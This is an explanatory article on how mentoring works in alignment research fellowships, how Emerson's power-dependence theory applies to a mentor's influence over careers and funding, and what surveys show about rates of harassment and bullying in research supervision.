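# Power and Misconduct in Alignment Research Mentoring

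## How does mentoring in alignment research work, and what counts as misconduct?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they do not. The field is young, and most people enter it by working for a few months under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises a less experienced one's project, whether or not the mentor also employs them. The mentee gets a project, advice and an introduction to the field, while the mentor gets help with their own research and, often, a lasting influence on the mentee's prospects. As with supervision in any profession, this relationship can involve sexual harassment, bullying, exploitation or retaliation against people who complain.

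Some alignment researchers reverse-engineer neural networks (interpretability). Others design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them (AI control), write tests for dangerous abilities, or study mathematically what it would take to trust an artificial agent. Programmes that train newcomers have also spread into neighbouring subjects. MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, now also takes people for AI policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

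### Why newcomers look for a mentor

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, has argued that training a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out along the way, and that the training often requires an apprenticeship with one of the few available mentors. Part of what a mentor knows is hard to write down, so a newcomer learns it by working alongside them. Kidd has a stake in this argument because MATS exists to arrange such apprenticeships, but it fits what other programmes report. LASR Labs, a London programme, tells applicants that learning to judge which projects are promising often takes many years.

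A determined newcomer can do a lot alone. SPAR's *Advice for applying*, written for candidates to a part-time remote programme, recommends following an online curriculum and replicating published papers. But studying alone does not give newcomers someone who can tell them that a research question is not worth a year's work, or someone who will vouch for them afterwards. A programme can also provide contacts. One former fellow told MATS in an alumni survey that the programme had left them knowing more people and aware of more opportunities.

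Mentoring places are hard to get. Kidd has put the MATS acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many of the people it turns away are already proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. At SPAR in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects found a mentor, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The shortage is largely of places with particular mentors, since the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

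### The programmes

Full-time fellowships are the most intensive route. MATS's first full-scale cohort, in 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to its *Summer 2022*. The winter cohort that followed had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to *Winter 2023*. *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per mentor has dropped from more than four to just over one, but the load is uneven, and one interpretability mentor has supervised about 60 MATS scholars over the years.

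Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 45 mentors for the cohort that began in January 2026. Thirteen of them are staff of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Constellation expects many fellows to take jobs at the organisations that supply the mentors.

At LASR Labs, teams of three or four participants share a supervisor and write an academic paper together. It named six supervisors for its winter 2026 round, which would mean roughly 18 to 24 participants if each supervisor had one team. Some smaller fellowships are similar, such as Cambridge ERA:AI, which pays its fellows for ten weeks of in-person research.

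Part-time programmes reach more people and require less of them. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round, for which it had expected to accept over 200 mentees. Its mentors supervise for two to ten hours a week and are free to choose their mentees or take none. At AI Safety Camp, which also runs online, the supervisor is a "project lead", who may be only a year into a PhD or have just finished a programme like MATS. Leads can therefore be only slightly more senior than their team members, but they still select the team and guide its work. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing entry, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gives 27 projects for the 2026 camp.

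| Programme | Format | Size | Stipend | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time, Berkeley or London | 120 fellows, 100 mentors (summer 2026) | $6,400 a month (winter 2027) | Free, with meals |
| Astra | About 5 months, full-time, Berkeley | 45 mentors (January 2026 cohort) | $8,400 a month | Not among the benefits listed |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time, London | Teams of 3–4; six supervisors (winter 2026) | £15,000 in total (winter 2027) | Not among the benefits listed; food and flights free |
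| SPAR | 3 months, remote, 5–20 hours a week | More than 130 projects (spring 2026) | None, on SPAR's 2025 terms | None (remote) |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, online, about 10 hours a week | 27 projects (2026) | No funds for stipends when 2026 leads applied | None (online) |

Much supervision happens outside any programme. A researcher reads a newcomer's drafts, answers questions by message or takes the newcomer on as a co-author, and often nobody writes down what each owes the other. Many of these arrangements begin inside a programme and continue after it ends. SPAR reports that many pairs keep working together after its three-month programme, and LASR Labs reports that many of its alumni still work with their supervisors. By then, the programme staff whom the mentee could have asked for help may no longer be involved.

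### From application to first job

A hypothetical software engineer applying to the January 2027 MATS cohort fills in a general application, sits a 20-minute reasoning test and names two referees by early September. The programme's staff run this stage and the next, which can include a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for experimental work. They may also send her referees a form. She then picks the "streams" she wants to join, each with one or more mentors and a common research agenda. In October the mentors take over. They read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set their own tests, and rank the people they would like to work with. A matching process combines their rankings with hers, and MATS sends offers in November.

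In January she moves into free housing in Berkeley. How she gets a project depends on the stream. The "megastream" of summer 2026 had a pool of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere. Researchers pitched dozens of projects at the start, and fellows had about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project became its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. Our engineer can expect at least an hour a week with her mentor, plus messages in between.

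She also has a research manager, who works for MATS and not for the mentor. Research managers help with research strategy, clear obstacles and track deadlines, including those for grant applications. They meet most fellows and mentors every week, which makes the research manager the one person who regularly hears from both sides. Halfway through the programme she submits a research plan, and at the end she presents her results at a symposium.

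Then she can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, with continued mentorship and $7,680 a month. MATS says that more than 80% of applicants get one. Her job prospects after that look good, since MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Fellows are sometimes hired by their mentor's organisation or the one they worked with during the fellowship. One Astra alumnus joined Redwood Research, where his mentor worked, and now runs a team there. Another worked with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and joined its policy staff straight after the fellowship. Constellation picked these examples for a recruiting page, so they don't show how often this happens.

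Funders pay for much of this, though a fellow may never meet one during the programme. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match donations to AI Safety Camp, up to a limit, until the end of March 2026. Our engineer is more likely to deal with a funder later, when she needs a grant of her own. People move between the roles of mentee, mentor and grantmaker within a few years, so she may already know someone there. One MATS alumnus, for example, is a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the field.

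### The communities around the field

Alignment research overlaps with two movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website for people who want to reason better. Both movements took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and both still have ties to the field. MATS advertises on LessWrong, and LASR Labs on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kidd organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland before he joined MATS. Personal networks also play some part in admissions. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages applicants to include a referee from Constellation's own network when they can.

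Many alignment researchers belong to neither the effective altruism nor the rationalist community. Some people joined LASR Labs after a decade as engineers at Google, and others after doctorates in chemistry or physics, with no earlier work on AI safety. Its supervisors come from companies, universities and the British government's AI Security Institute. AI Safety Camp deliberately recruits outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London. An incident in either community can therefore show what is possible where work and social life mix, but it is weak evidence about mentees elsewhere, such as in a university laboratory with no link to either.

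### Kinds of misconduct

Misconduct here means the mistreatment of people. Sexual harassment is unwelcome sexual conduct, or hostility based on sex, that violates someone's dignity or affects their work. Legal definitions vary by country, but researchers who study sexual harassment commonly divide it into three forms. All the examples below are invented.

*Gender harassment* is contempt or hostility towards people because of their sex or gender. It need not involve sexual interest. For example, a mentor might say in front of the group that women are rarely good at theory, and have the only woman in his stream take notes every week while the men present their results.

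*Unwanted sexual attention* covers unwelcome advances, comments and touching. At the extreme it includes sexual assault, which is also a crime. An example of unwanted sexual attention is a mentor who sends a fellow late-night messages about his looks and continues after he asks her to stop.

*Sexual coercion* means tying a professional benefit to sexual cooperation, or a professional harm to refusal. For example, a mentor might let a fellow know that it would be easier to support her extension if she came away with him for the weekend. He never has to state a bargain, because she knows how much his support matters.

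*Bullying* is repeated abuse of a position to intimidate, humiliate or undermine someone. An example is a mentor who reads a mentee's code aloud on the group call every week and invites the others to laugh at it. A single sharp remark is not bullying. Sustained criticism is not necessarily bullying either, if it is aimed at the work and the mentee can answer back.

*Exploitation* means taking labour or credit from someone in no position to refuse. For example, a mentee signs up for ten hours a week on a remote project but works thirty because her mentor keeps hinting at a job. The paper on her experiments then carries only the mentor's name. Long hours alone do not prove exploitation, since plenty of fellows choose them, but this mentee worked them because of the hints about a job.

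*Retaliation* is harm done to someone because they complained or supported a complaint. For example, a fellow supports her housemate's complaint about a mentor by telling programme staff what she saw. A month later, because she spoke to staff, the mentor tells a hiring manager that she is "difficult". This is retaliation even though she made no complaint herself, and whether or not the programme upheld her housemate's.

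None of this is research fraud, which universities often call misconduct too. The US Public Health Service's rules, for instance, define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and their 2024 revision expressly excludes disputes over authorship and credit from plagiarism. The mentee whose name disappeared from the paper could therefore have a serious grievance that a research integrity office has no power to hear. Conversely, a mentor may invent data while treating everyone around them well.

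Poor mentoring is harder to separate from misconduct, because the damage can look much the same to the mentee. Some mentors cancel meetings, give vague advice or back a project that was never going to work. In a twelve-week fellowship with an hour of supervision a week, three missed meetings are a quarter of the total, and a mentee may leave with nothing to show an employer. These problems usually call for better mentoring or a different mentor rather than a disciplinary process. But the reason for the behaviour can make it misconduct. A mentor who stops replying to everyone during a busy month is merely unreliable, but if he stops replying only to the mentee who complained about him, he is retaliating.

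## How much can one mentor decide about a mentee's future?

A mentor decides a few things about a mentee directly, such as whether to take her on and what she works on. Other people, such as grantmakers and hiring managers, make most of the decisions that shape her career. But alignment research is a small field, and many of those people know the mentor and may ask what he thinks of her. How much power this gives him depends on how badly she wants what they offer and where else she could get it.

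### Power as dependence

The standard account of this kind of power comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Richard Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship, not a person, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. He started from dependence, arguing that B depends on A more when B cares more about a goal that A can help or hinder, and less when B can more easily reach that goal some other way. For example, a second job offer in the same city reduces a mentee's dependence more than one that would require her to emigrate.

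Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The same equation holds with A and B swapped, because each usually needs something from the other. A's *power advantage* is P(A over B) − P(B over A). Emerson gave no formula for combining B's desire with B's alternatives; he thought that was a question for experiment. His theory can therefore predict whether a change will raise or lower a mentor's power, but not how much power a particular mentor has.

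On this definition, a mentor has power even if he never uses it, and that power extends beyond the work that created it. In Emerson's example, a young woman badly wants to date, and a man takes her out now and then while seeing other women. He notices his advantage and makes sexual advances to find out how far it goes. A mentee who depends on a mentor for her career may likewise struggle to refuse him something unrelated to research. She may also persuade herself that she does not mind. Emerson called this *cost reduction* and pointed out that it makes one demand less painful but leaves the weaker person just as exposed to the next.

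In this theory, authority is power that a group supports and limits. Emerson wrote that a dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other faculty support the demand. If the dean tried to make the professor polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. A mentor's authority over research plans and deadlines has similar limits, but colleagues can only take the mentee's side if they know what the mentor asked for, and there may be no one else at a weekly one-to-one meeting to hear it.

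The theory has some support from workplaces. *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power and Task* reports a survey of 53 managers. Those who depended more on other people felt less powerful, and those whom others depended on for career support felt more powerful, as Emerson's equation predicts. However, the sample was small, the managers were describing their own impressions, and the study did not cover research mentoring.

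### What a mentor controls

The table applies the theory to nine things a mentee may want. Programmes differ, and a mentor on a remote part-time project may have no say in several of these things.

| What the mentee wants | What the mentor can do | Her alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rank her high, low or not at all | Other mentors and programmes |
| Weekly time | Give more than the minimum, or less | Programme staff and other fellows |
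| A good project | Propose it, steer it or drop it | Another project, at the cost of lost weeks |
| Authorship | Propose who appears on the paper and in what order | An appeal to co-authors, or a paper of her own |
| An extension | Offer to continue, and tell the programme how she did | A job, a grant or another programme |
| References | Praise her, hedge or decline | Referees who have seen less of her research |
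| Introductions | Choose whom she meets | Events, other fellows and writing to strangers |
| A job | Hire her, or recommend her to his employer | Other employers |
| A grant | Advise a grantmaker for or against her | Other funders |

A mentee's alternatives are best before she starts. MATS compares its application process to applying to PhD supervisors, and a candidate may apply to any number of streams within the research areas where she has progressed. If one mentor turns her down, another may accept her. If she changes mentors after starting, she loses time. A fellow who switches in week six of a twelve-week programme has half of it left to learn a new subject and produce something an employer will want to read.

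A mentor's reference is hard to replace because he may be the only experienced researcher who has watched a mentee's work every week, and an employer may wonder why she has not named him. MATS asks referees to fill in a form instead of writing a letter, so an applicant may never learn what a former mentor said about her. Withheld introductions are even harder to detect. A mentee can ask a programme why it rejected her, but she will not know about an email introducing her that her mentor decided not to send.

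### One person in several roles

The powers on this list matter more when one person holds several of them. A mentor may also work for a likely employer, advise a funder and know the people who run the next programme. Julia Wise's *Power dynamics between people in EA* (2022) describes how this works in effective altruism, drawing on her work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where she advised people in difficult situations. Someone who works for an organisation or sits on its board can affect whom it hires or funds without taking part in the decision, because colleagues hear their opinion. Someone who has no money to give can still influence grants if grantmakers listen to them.

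Wise also wrote that junior people often feel, correctly, that senior people are assessing them as possible hires or grantees: "Every lunch feels a bit like a job interview." The senior person may not notice this. When Wise asks someone in the community for a favour, she does not feel she is pulling rank, but she thinks the other person may agree to more than she intended. These observations come from one experienced adviser rather than a survey, so they show how the problem arises but not how often.

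Public records show many overlapping roles in alignment research. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS had mentors from Anthropic and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Both have since hired MATS alumni. Astra has mentors from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

Some mentors hand out money themselves. Manifund, an online grants platform, gives each of its "regrantors" a budget of $100,000 or more to award at their own discretion. Regrantors have included Kidd and, according to Manifund, the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, who has found people to fund partly through his mentoring.

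Organisations that employ researchers also advise funders. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026. The panel included FAR AI and CHAI, which both do alignment research. The fund says the panel's advice is not binding. Other advice leaves no public record. One effective altruist has written that grantmakers sometimes asked for their opinion of grant applicants.

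None of this shows that any of these people or organisations misused a role, and the overlap often helps mentees. People who already know a researcher's work can act quickly. In August 2023, for example, Kidd and three other regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research organisation founded by a MATS alumnus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million. But a mentor who can start a mentee's career by recommending them to a funder can also hold it back by criticising them or saying nothing.

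### The size of the field and its funding

One estimate put AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research, at about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers in 2025, about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy. The real number may be much higher, because the estimate relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of guesswork, and its author has revised earlier figures upwards. Even if the number were twice as high, a mentor with several years in one specialism could know a large share of the people who hire for it.

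Far fewer people decide on grants. A former grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worked full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving has told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

Manifund's rough figures for donations by 13 funders add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which $409 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, directed $60 million. Some of Coefficient's $409 million came from a fund that is not only for AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a narrower figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training new people, which would make its share 69%. These figures leave out what AI companies spend on safety research by their own staff.

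Coefficient's share of donations is probably falling, even though it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, up from $351 million. Manifund's figures put its share at about 54% of expected donations that year, partly because the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. The number of funders can also overstate how independent they are, because some share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two people who provide most of Coefficient's money, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. That fund has its own evaluators, though, so a researcher whom Coefficient's staff dislike could still get some of Moskovitz's money through it.

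Coefficient Giving now requires fewer people to agree before it makes a grant. It says a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This saves applicants time, but it may also give a mentor's private opinion more weight, whether the mentor uses it to help or to harm, because fewer people are there to question it.

AI Safety Camp's account of its money troubles shows how such concentration can look to someone who needs funding. In 2024 the camp was short of money for future editions, and someone asked publicly why Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had not funded it. One organiser gave several possible reasons. The camp did not fit the funder's programmes, so it had not applied to them. It had made one brief request in 2023, without success, to replace money frozen after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The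 organiser had also heard that another organisation had to choose research topics the funder's staff liked. The organiser had criticised the funder online for supporting AI companies, too, and thought this had not helped. The organiser stood by the criticism but intended to word such things more carefully in future.

That is good evidence that the organiser felt dependent on the funder, because the organiser planned to speak differently about a funder whose money the camp might need. It is not evidence that the funder punished anyone. A poor fit with the funder's programmes explains the lack of a grant at least as well as punishment does, and the camp found enough money elsewhere to keep running. A mentee may be even more cautious, because she has less public standing than the head of a programme, but a case about an organisation and a funder can't show that.

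### Ten decisions and ten employers

An example with invented numbers shows how far one mentor's influence might extend. A fellow faces ten decisions about his career in a year, and ten employers might hire him. His mentor leads a team at one AI company, used to work at another and advises a nonprofit.

| The mentor's part | Career decisions | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | 3: admission, project, order of authors | 1: her own team |
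| Influences | 3: extension, computing budget, a workshop invitation | 2: her former employer and the nonprofit |
| May give an opinion if someone asks | 3: a grant, a desk in a shared office, a first job | 4: places where a hiring manager knows her |
| Has no part | 1: anonymous review of his paper | 3: places where nobody knows her |

She could affect nine of the ten decisions, but she makes only three of them herself. She could also affect hiring at seven of the ten employers, but she controls it at only one. Her influence over the other six decisions and six employers depends on someone asking for her opinion and believing it.

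Suppose that each of the ten employers has a 20% chance of offering him a job, independently of the others. His chance of at least one offer is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If she halved his chances at the seven employers she can reach, it would fall to 1 − 0.9⁷ × 0.8³, or about 76%. If she reduced his chances at all seven to zero, it would be about 49%. So even a very hostile mentor could not keep him out of the field, although she could make his search much harder.

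The result is worse if his research is specialised. Suppose only four of the ten employers do his kind of work, and she can reach all four. His chance of an offer in his own subject starts at 59%, then falls to 34% if she halves his chances at each employer and to zero if she ruins them. A mentee's dependence therefore has less to do with the size of the field than with how many employers want his particular skills and have no connection to his mentor.

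Real employers talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent and a bad opinion can spread. But they may also ignore one bad reference when the rest of an application is strong. The fellow doesn't know which employers would call his mentor. If he is cautious, he may act as if all ten would, and defer to her more than her actual influence warrants.

### What makes mentees less dependent

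Growth in the field gives mentees more places to go. The estimate of 1,100 people also suggests that technical AI safety organisations have grown in number by about 24% a year, and their staff by about 21%. Early-career researchers also have more funders to try. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers in September 2026. It offers up to $200,000 and takes 12 days on average to decide, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 people who can each approve quick grants from their own budget. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, closed in August 2026, and its successor has one full-time member of staff.

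Growth also gives mentors more people to choose from. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in nearby and befriends one of them, who then needs the other less and slowly comes to dominate their games. A mentor with many applicants is in the same position as the child with two playmates. Growth should therefore help a fellow who has finished a programme and can choose between several employers more than an applicant who is still trying to get in.

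Most of the employers can't hire many people in a year, because the 67 technical organisations active in 2025 had only about nine full-time staff each on average. A mentee with good options outside the field is safer. An experienced software engineer, for example, can go back to a well-paid job if a mentor treats her badly. But if she believes that alignment research is the most important work in the world, she may find that option much harder to accept, which in Emerson's terms makes her more dependent.

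Published research lets strangers judge a mentee's ability for themselves, especially when her part in it is clear. MATS credits one of its alumni with work on a well-known paper about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. The paper has 19 authors and, by MATS's count, 757 citations. Any employer can read a paper like that, but one who wants to know what a particular author did will probably ask a senior co-author, who may be the mentor.

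Some programmes provide for a mentee's basic needs so that the mentor doesn't control them. MATS provides a stipend, housing and, for fellows who come to the United States from abroad, J-1 visas. A mentor who loses interest in a project can't stop the stipend. This protection ends with the programme, when the fellow needs a job or a grant and the mentor's reference and contacts matter most.

New donors could weaken the largest funder's position further. Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion when it went public in November 2026. The promises are not legally binding, nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the money comes,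 mentees will have more funders to approach. But Anthropic's researchers already mentor fellows, and some of them may become donors too, so a single mentor could hold one more role.

Mentors also rely on mentees to do research and finish papers, and they need a good enough reputation to attract strong applicants later. This gives a mentee some power, especially late in a project that nobody else could complete. She has less if the mentor supervises many people and could easily manage without her. His reputation suffers only if former mentees talk about how he treated them.

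The balance of power can also change as careers develop. Wise knew two people who had each hired the other at different times, and a former mentee may one day assess her mentor's grant application. But Wise thought that people who looked up to someone as newcomers may stay under that person's influence even after becoming equals in other ways.

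## How common is misconduct in research mentoring?

Surveys of academic science suggest that supervisors bully roughly one doctoral student in ten. Faculty or staff sexually harass between a fifth and a half of women students, if harassment includes sexist remarks as well as sexual advances. These surveys weren't designed to measure alignment fellowships, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in research mentoring than of how often it goes wrong in this field.

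### Sexual harassment of students

The main review of this research, the US National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), concluded that 20–50% of women students, and more than half of women faculty and staff, encounter sexually harassing conduct in academia. The student figure is based on two large surveys, one at Penn State University and one across the University of Texas System. In both, students marked which specific behaviours on a list they had experienced from faculty or staff. Response rates at Penn State were 27% among the 11,023 undergraduates who received the survey, 41% among the 4,000 graduate and law students on the main campus, and 46% among the 889 students at the medical campus.

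Harassment rates varied by subject. In Texas, faculty or staff had harassed about 20% of women studying science and 27% of women studying engineering, according to the American Geosciences Institute (2018). Among women at medical schools, the figure was almost half. The comparison covered science, engineering, medicine and all other subjects, so there is no separate rate for computer science, which is closer to most alignment work. Men earned 82% of US bachelor's degrees in computer sciences in 2013 and 81% in engineering, so harassment rates in the two fields may also be similar, but that is a guess.

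Most of this harassment consists of sexist or sexually offensive language, gestures or pictures rather than demands for sex. The National Academies cite a 2016 survey of 525 graduate students by Rosenthal, Smidt and Freyd, in which such language, gestures or pictures made up 59% of the incidents and bribes or threats made up less than 4%. Faculty or staff had harassed 38% of the women and 23% of the men, and most of those women had experienced more than one incident.

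The 38% is the share of women harassed by any faculty or staff member, including lecturers and administrators, so it doesn't show how many were harassed by their own mentor. It also doesn't show what share of mentors harass, because one professor can make sexist jokes to forty students. More of the women, 58%, were harassed by fellow students.

### Bullying by supervisors

The highest figures for bullying cover everyone at work. Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, commissioned an open online survey that drew 4,267 usable responses, according to *Understanding Research Culture*. Of those who answered, 43% had experienced bullying or harassment at work (49% of women and 34% of men), Times Higher Education reported in 2020. Wellcome reported that 61% had witnessed it. Witness figures are likely to be higher because when a mentor humiliates a student in a group meeting, everyone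 else there witnesses it. Among British PhD students in HEPI's *PhD Life* (2020), 25% had experienced bullying and 47% had seen it.

*The arduous journey* covers 6,356 PhD students in 34 countries, of whom 22% had experienced bullying. Supervisors were the most common source, cited by 48% of the bullied students, or about 11% of all the students. The data appear to come from the 2019 round of a survey by the journal *Nature*. Chemistry World reported a bullying rate of 21% for that round, based on more than 6,300 volunteers.

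German doctoral networks surveyed their own members in the same year. Between 10% and 13% said a superior had bullied them at least once, according to Elephant in the Lab. *Hostile Advisors* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,101 doctoral students at a large US research university. It counted only sustained hostility from an advisor and classified between 5.8% and 12.4% of the students as having experienced it, depending on the threshold used.

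These results look similar, but some of the similarity may be chance. The German study counted even a single episode, while the American study counted only a pattern, so the German rate should be clearly higher if students in the two places had the same experiences.

*Nature* repeated its survey in 2025 and received 3,785 responses. About 43% of respondents had experienced discrimination or harassment, and in around four in ten bullying cases the student named a supervisor as the bully (Nature, 2025). *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that 17% of the 568 respondents studying in the United States had been bullied. If they named supervisors as often as students worldwide did, about 7% of them were bullied by a supervisor.

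Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, surveyed people with doctorates from Dutch universities and asked those who had graduated in the previous ten years about bad experiences. In its *More than two in five PhD graduates*, 21% of the women and 14% of the men in this group reported bullying during the PhD, and 10.5% of the women and 1.1% of the men reported sexual intimidation. The figures do not distinguish misconduct by professors from misconduct by fellow students or other people whom candidates met through the PhD, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Nearly half of female PhD candidates experience inappropriate behaviour* (2026).

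Even so, 86% of recent Dutch graduates were generally satisfied with their PhD. A fellowship could likewise get excellent satisfaction scores while some of its mentors were mistreating people, so it would have to ask about mistreatment directly.

Chen and colleagues also found that students with abusive advisors had worse outcomes, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much mentoring support each student received. They suggest that poor mentoring harms students more than open hostility does. That may be right, but a hostile advisor is also likely to give less support. If so, adjusting for support hides part of the harm that the hostility caused.

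*With great power comes great responsibility* analyzes 2,604 survey responses from current and former researchers, 76% of whom said their supervisor's attitude had a moderate or severe impact on mental health. That figure isn't necessarily a misconduct rate, because a supervisor can have that effect through indifference or constant worry about deadlines, without bullying anyone.

### Why the estimates differ

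The wording of a survey question can affect the measured rate of misconduct more than anything else. In *Measuring Workplace Sexual Harassment*, Adams and Walia (2025) asked the same 900 US workers, recruited through an online survey platform, three versions of a question about the previous 12 months.

| What the researchers asked about | Women answering yes | Men answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| "Sexual harassment", with no definition | 19.2% | 6.5% |
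| Three forms of harassment, each with a definition | 34.7% | 19.8% |
| A list of 16 behaviours, without the label | 57.6% | 46.5% |

The rate for women tripled although the women and their experiences were the same. *Reported incidence rates of work-related sexual harassment in the United States*, a 2003 review by Ilies and colleagues, found a similar gap across different surveys. On average, 24% of women said they had experienced sexual harassment, and 58% reported behaviours that researchers would classify as harassment.

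Researchers disagree about which figure is better. Critics of the list method point out that it counts behaviour whether or not it hurt anyone. One item is whether somebody "treated you differently because of your sex", which could describe a serious injustice or a minor annoyance. Some researchers also suspect that the list picks up behaviour that isn't harassment, because men's rates are so close to women's.

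Defenders of the list method reply that people rarely use the word "harassment" for sexist hostility, even when it harms them. The National Academies found that women who experienced the listed behaviours suffered similar psychological and professional effects whether or not they called it harassment. The list method is therefore better for finding out what happens in a laboratory or fellowship, but a poor guide to how many people would want to make a complaint.

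Wording probably also explains some of the differences between student surveys. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 5% of US students reported sexual harassment, compared with 38% of women in the study by Rosenthal and colleagues. The *Nature* figure includes men, and the survey offered "sexism or gender discrimination" as a separate answer, which 22% chose. Many students may have put a professor's sexist remarks under that answer. A stricter definition also lowers the rate. When researchers for the US military counted only behaviour that met a legal definition of sexual harassment, the yearly rate for servicewomen was 21.4%.

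Survey results also depend on who answers. aritang, in notes on *Nature*'s 2025 data, describes the respondents as self-selecting, and the Wellcome survey was open to volunteers too. Nobody can calculate a response rate for such surveys, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Students with a grievance may be more eager to take part. Ilies and colleagues found that surveys of randomly chosen people gave substantially lower incidence rates than surveys of whoever was easy to reach. The bias can also run the other way, since someone who found the experience humiliating may avoid a survey about it. At Penn State, nearly three-quarters of the undergraduates didn't answer, and they could have had better or worse experiences than those who did.

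Surveys can also miss the people with the worst experiences because those people have left. The Dutch survey included only people who finished a doctorate, so a student whose supervisor drove her out in the second year would not appear in it. Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of loss may have lowered their own estimate.

A survey question about a whole PhD should produce a higher rate of harassment than one about the past year, because a longer period gives people more chances to experience it. But people forget everyday remarks and remember the serious incidents, so the National Academies recommend asking about the last one or two years.

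Better national figures may take a while. The US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, set out three options in its *Measuring Sexual Harassment Implementation Plan* (2024): a new survey of the scientific workforce, a supplement to a survey, or extra questions in an existing one.

### Where the risk is higher

Willness and colleagues (2007), in *A meta analysis of the antecedents and consequences*, combined 41 studies with nearly 70,000 respondents and found that, of the factors they examined, the strongest predictor of sexual harassment was how far people thought their organisation tolerated it. Researchers measure this perception by asking whether complaining would be risky, whether anyone would take a complaint seriously and whether offenders would face sanctions.

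That finding is a correlation, and the cause could run in either direction. People may harass more where they expect to get away with it, but someone who has experienced harassment and seen nothing happen will also conclude that the organisation tolerates it. Experiments give some support to the first explanation. The National Academies report describes one involving college men who had said they might be willing to coerce someone sexually. These men were more likely to sexually exploit a female trainee after watching an authority figure behave exploitatively. Experiments also suggest that harassment is less likely when authority figures do not accept it. These were short laboratory studies, mostly of students, so they show that a senior person's example can matter, but not how much in a real research group.

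Women also experience more harassment where most of their colleagues are men. In the US federal courts, women who worked almost entirely with men were 1.68 times as likely to face gender harassment as women in balanced groups. This evidence is correlational too, and workplaces with few women may differ in other ways, such as how much they reward aggression or how long colleagues have worked together.

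The committee also considers dependence on one mentor a risk, because an advisor often controls a student's project, funding and career advice, and the two may spend a lot of time alone together. This fits Emerson's theory of power, but the direct evidence, mainly interviews and comparisons between workplaces, is weaker than for tolerance. Ilies and colleagues found more harassment in organisations with large differences in power between levels. The military had the highest rate, at 69% of women, compared with 58% in academia and 46% in the private sector. But the military and academia also have more men than the private sector, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of the sex ratio.

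Harassment by equals complicates any theory that puts power at the centre. In most settings, coworkers and fellow students harass women more often than superiors do, partly because they outnumber superiors. A student with thirty classmates and two supervisors could easily experience more harassment from classmates even if each supervisor were more likely to harass than each classmate. Remote field sites seem to be an exception, because women there mostly reported harassment by people senior to them. The survey of these sites was distributed through personal networks, so its overall harassment rate of 64% is not an estimate for field scientists in general.

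General rudeness is another warning sign. Willness and colleagues report that in two groups of women Lim and Cortina studied in 2005, only 1–3% had experienced sexual harassment alone, while 22% had experienced it together with other mistreatment. A mentor who regularly belittles people is therefore worth a programme's attention even if no one has mentioned anything sexual, although these figures don't show that most rude mentors harass anyone.

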